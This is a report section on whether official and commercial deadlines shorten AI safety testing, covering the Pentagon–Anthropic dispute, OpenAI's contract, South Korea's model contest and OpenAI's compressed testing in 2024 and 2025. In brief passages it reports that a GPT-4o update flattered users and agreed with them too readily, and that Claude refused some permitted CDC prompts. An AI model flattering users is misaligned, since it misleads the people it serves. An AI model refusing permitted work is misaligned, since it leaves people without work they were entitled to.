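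### When the Pentagon's 30 days begin

The Department of War's 30-day limit for putting new models into service starts at a model's public release, so the company decides when the 30 days begin. An extra month of testing before release does not count toward the limit, which therefore gives the developer no direct reason to test less at that stage. The limit puts time pressure on the work after release, when engineers prepare a version for military networks and the department checks it.

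According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot update its model Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the department then test each new model's security and evaluate it before anyone may use it in operations. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with set baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises these evaluations.

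Suppose a company needs 15 days to prepare the military version of a model and the department needs 30 to test it. If this work starts on the day of public release, the model is 15 days late, or the department has to halve its testing. If the company hands the model over 15 days before release, the department can run all its tests on time. The department can therefore meet the limit without cutting tests when suppliers share their models early, provided they don't change them afterwards.

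Holland & Knight expects the new criteria to favour suppliers that update often, and suggests some companies may need separate products for defence. Anthropic already had one, called Claude Gov, with fewer usage restrictions than the public version and a monitoring system that could not intervene. A separate version requires more testing, because good results for the public model may not apply to a model with different safeguards.

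There is little sign so far that the 30-day limit has decided who gets a contract. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put several companies' technology on its classified networks. The Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* lists seven companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat who has criticised the department's use of AI, counts Oracle as an eighth. One of them, Reflection, had not publicly released any model by that date, so it had no record of delivering one within 30 days of release.

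Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had given Congress no meaningful details of its testing or safeguards. As evidence of success, the department had pointed to the 1.3 million employees who used its AI tools. Warren's office had asked in an earlier letter whether officials evaluated xAI's safety assurances before they reportedly allowed its model, Grok, into classified systems. The letters show that Congress lacked information, but they aren't evidence that the department skipped the tests.

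### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon's other demand, for "any lawful use" terms, led to a much more serious dispute. In autumn 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the chatbot service GenAI.mil. Officials wanted the company to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person in control.

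Anthropic based its restriction on weapons partly on testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department by e-mail that, judging by Claude's training and tests, the company did not consider it safe for weapons or surveillance. Amodei wrote publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He gave no test results, so outsiders could not judge how unreliable the systems were. He offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, and said it had not accepted. He objected to surveillance mainly because of civil liberties, a concern that testing could not resolve.

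On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

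The two sides exchanged drafts until the end. In Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the last draft had made "virtually no progress" and included wording that would let the department ignore the safeguards. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the ultimatum expired, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then applied the supply chain label.

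The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. But officials objected to a private company deciding such questions for the military. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Safeguards had also obstructed public work in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix this.

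Two courts later reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the company could not see, change or switch off a model the department had installed. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that an "overly constrained" model might stop unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The same court had earlier declined to intervene while the case continued, weighing the financial risk to one company against judges managing military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic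 PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

A company that set a safety limit because of its own tests, then drops it without new evidence, is overriding a safety review. Anthropic would have done this for autonomous weapons if it had accepted the terms. The department could reply that its own testers, not the supplier, decide whether a weapon works well enough. That is reasonable if those testers have the staff and authority to reject a weapon, but Hegseth had cut their office by more than half the year before.

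Hegseth, the head of a government department, set Anthropic a deadline for contract terms, not for a working system. The January AI strategy had given officials until 8 July to put "any lawful use" into contracts. Hegseth's ultimatum expired 131 days earlier, and his department had first made the demand before the strategy existed. He therefore did not need to threaten Anthropic in February to meet his own deadline. The better explanation is that he wanted the restrictions gone and set a short deadline to force a decision.

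### OpenAI's quick agreement

On 26 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was discussing classified work with the department and wanted the same limits as Anthropic, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI reached an agreement the next day, a few hours after the action against Anthropic.

Altman soon wrote to staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. He said the company had been trying to calm the dispute and prevent a much worse outcome. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, including surveillance with data bought from commercial sellers. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security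 Agency would need a separate contract. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance wording a significant improvement but pointed out that it did not deal with autonomous weapons.

Altman's statement is the clearest admission by any company in the dispute that it rushed, but he was talking about the contract. He did not say that anyone had shortened the testing of a model. Signing the contract did not put a model into service, and ChatGPT's launch on the unclassified GenAI.mil was still months away.

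The agreement requires AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems to first pass rigorous tests in realistic conditions, according to a clause published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The clause cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 2023. OpenAI says the directive's current standards will still apply to its models even if the department later weakens them. If this is right, a waiver from the department's Barrier Removal Board would not release the department from its promise to OpenAI. But legal experts told Nolan they doubted that the added restrictions were enforceable, and OpenAI has published only parts of the contract.

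OpenAI also kept control of its "safety stack", the software that checks how people use the model, and may update it during the contract. It will provide the models only through the cloud, because an autonomous weapon would need a model installed on it. The company argued that these technical limits protect better than Anthropic's usage policy, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Jeremy Lewin, a US official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been offered similar wording and trusted it to different degrees.

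Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic created an opening that a rival could fill within hours, though he had not given OpenAI a deadline. In the February meeting, he had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. When several companies can do the same work, the one that insists on a limit may lose the contract without changing how the military uses AI. Critics such as Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania thought the companies should have refused together, a conclusion that would also follow from the race models.

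### Replacing Claude in 180 days

Because of the dispute, the department told its offices on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, by 1 September. Staff had used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other work, so they needed to find other models and test whether these could do the same jobs.

New suppliers told Reuters that since the dispute, the Pentagon has cut the time it takes to get them onto secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or longer to less than three months, according to KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects had taken 18 months.

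Officials could have saved most of that time harmlessly, by ending queues or accepting another office's completed work, or they could have dropped checks. The suppliers who described the change benefit from it and may not know which tests the department used to run. The cause is also uncertain, because the January strategy had already told officials to speed up security approvals. An investigator would need the test plans from before and after March to tell whether anyone dropped checks.

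Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil the day before the 180 days ended. The timing may be a coincidence, because Claude had never been on that service, so its removal left no gap there.

### South Korea's scheduled eliminations

South Korea has tied model development to deadlines more directly than the United States has. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, to build a national AI model with government support. The ministry planned to assess the teams about every six months and eliminate some until two remained in 2027. Their models were supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

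Unlike an ordinary company, a team in this contest cannot postpone its release to finish testing. If its model is not ready for an assessment, the team may lose its government-funded computing power and its place in the contest. Each team must also do better than at least one rival, as well as be on time. Teams are therefore likely to put less effort into safety tests that earn no points, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

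In January 2026, the ministry eliminated two teams instead of the planned one. Its assessment gave 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for experts' judgement and 25 for users' ratings. LG AI Research came first. The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud because teams had to develop their models independently and part of Naver Cloud's model came from the Chinese company Alibaba. It then reopened the competition for one place and chose Motif Technologies.

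Naver's disqualification may reflect time pressure, since taking over a finished component is quicker than training one and might tempt a team with five months. But developers without deadlines also borrow components, and using a well-tested part can be safer than building a new one. The ministry's decision did not concern a skipped safety test. The ministry also reopened the place, which shows that it was willing to change its schedule when the results were awkward.

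### Chinese developers and official dates

China's AI Plus targets concern the use of AI, so they don't require any developer to release a particular model by 2027. It is hard to find clear cases of a Chinese company changing its tests or its release to meet an official date. Alibaba released a model on the first day of the Lunar New Year in January 2025, but Reuters saw the timing as a response to the sudden success of DeepSeek, one of Alibaba's competitors.

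In one prominent case, the Chinese government's wishes seem to have delayed a model. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. Technical problems with the chips then held up the release. The government wanted independence from American suppliers but had set DeepSeek no fixed date for it, and the company apparently accepted a later release to pursue that goal.

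Moonshot, another Chinese developer, gave up some capability for safety in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to criminals. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor scored 33%, so the new model is still far better at hacking.

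Moonshot had a particular reason to act before release. It planned to let anyone download the model, and a company cannot monitor or withdraw copies on other people's computers. A determined user could also retrain the model to restore the missing skills. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, accepted a measurable loss during a period of national AI targets. The decision is little evidence of how long the company tested the model, or whether it would have accepted the same loss to avoid missing a deadline.

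### Shortened testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

The best-known reports of companies cutting back on safety testing do not involve government deadlines. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

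OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to present it before Google's event. A rival's conference can work much like a national deadline, because the company doesn't control the date and everyone can see whether it was late. But OpenAI chose to treat Google's date as its own, and could have launched a month later without breaking a promise to anyone.

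In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months earlier. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model designed to reason through difficult problems. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A test of a few days would presumably have missed them. OpenAI said that it had automated many tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time when testing for known dangers, but people may still need weeks to find an unexpected one.

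The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework, which sets out the risks it must control before a release. It added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, an example of the problem in the race models. It promised to confirm first that the overall risk had changed and to announce any such step publicly.

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on good scores and positive reactions from a sample of users. OpenAI also tightened its rules after this failure, saying it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch even when the scores looked good. More testing time might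 have made little difference, because the testers had already noticed the problem.

These accounts are more than a year and a half old, and far stronger models have replaced the ones they describe. They come mostly from unnamed employees, though OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. They are good evidence that a fixed date can shorten testing inside an AI company, but they don't show whether dates set by governments have the same effect.

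| Episode | Who set the date | What was due | Reported effect on safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 30-day limit | Defense Secretary | New models in service | None reported |
| Ultimatum to Anthropic | Defense Secretary | Contract terms | Anthropic kept its limits |
| OpenAI's agreement | Nobody, for OpenAI | Contract terms | None reported; terms amended after three days |
| Removal of Claude | Department of War | Replacement of a supplier | Faster approvals; effect on tests unknown |
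| South Korea's contest | Science ministry | Models for assessment | None reported |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI, with an eye on Google | Product launch | About a week for testing |
| o3, 2025 | OpenAI | Product launch | Under a week for some testers |

A government set the date in four of these seven episodes, and in two of the four, the 30-day limit and the Korean contest, the date applied to a model. No one has reported shortened safety testing in either case. Both reports of shortened testing concern commercial launches. This could mean that companies care more about competition than about official dates. It could also be that employees who test a consumer product can describe the testing to a journalist, while those who test a model for classified use risk prosecution if they do.

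### Government measures that add time

Some recent government action would give testers more time. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, the order gave several agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The agencies also had to develop a classified way of measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

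Giving the government early access delays a release only if the company would otherwise have launched sooner. A developer that already spends five weeks on final checks can let the government test during that time without delaying its launch. One that normally releases a model after ten days of checks would have to wait another 20 to provide the full 30. The order could therefore add the most time at companies with the shortest testing periods, but those companies have the strongest reason to decline a voluntary request or offer only a few days.

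The arrangement could also ease the Pentagon's time limit. The National Security Agency helps to design the new cyber tests and looks for weaknesses in chatbots before they join GenAI.mil. If it could use the cyber test results in its GenAI.mil reviews, it would have up to 60 days for each model, 30 before release and 30 after. However, the order covers only part of what testers look for, and it gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that has tested models for safety since the Biden administration. The office had recently announced new testing agreements with companies, but was told to take the announcement down.

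Government access soon became less voluntary than the order suggests. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration had set delivery dates for military AI in January, and by June it was delaying commercial models. The two policies are compatible if officials want to get the newest models first, but the delays also show that a government with its own AI deadlines can still stop a release when it sees a specific danger.

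In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A delay tied only to public release would not cover this use, because a company can use a model in its own research long before the public sees it. He also proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

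If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, the wait would take up a third to a half of each cycle. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the older model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the established companies. Large developers can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, but the wait would mainly affect whichever company had the strongest model and give its competitors time to catch up.

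A minimum wait before a model can be used can reduce the incentive to shorten testing to meet a deadline. When a launch date is fixed, each day a team cuts from testing helps it finish on time. Under a 60-day wait, cutting a 40-day test to 20 days would not let the team use the model any sooner. That wait would be too short for a test that needs 120 days, unless the evaluators also had the power to extend it.
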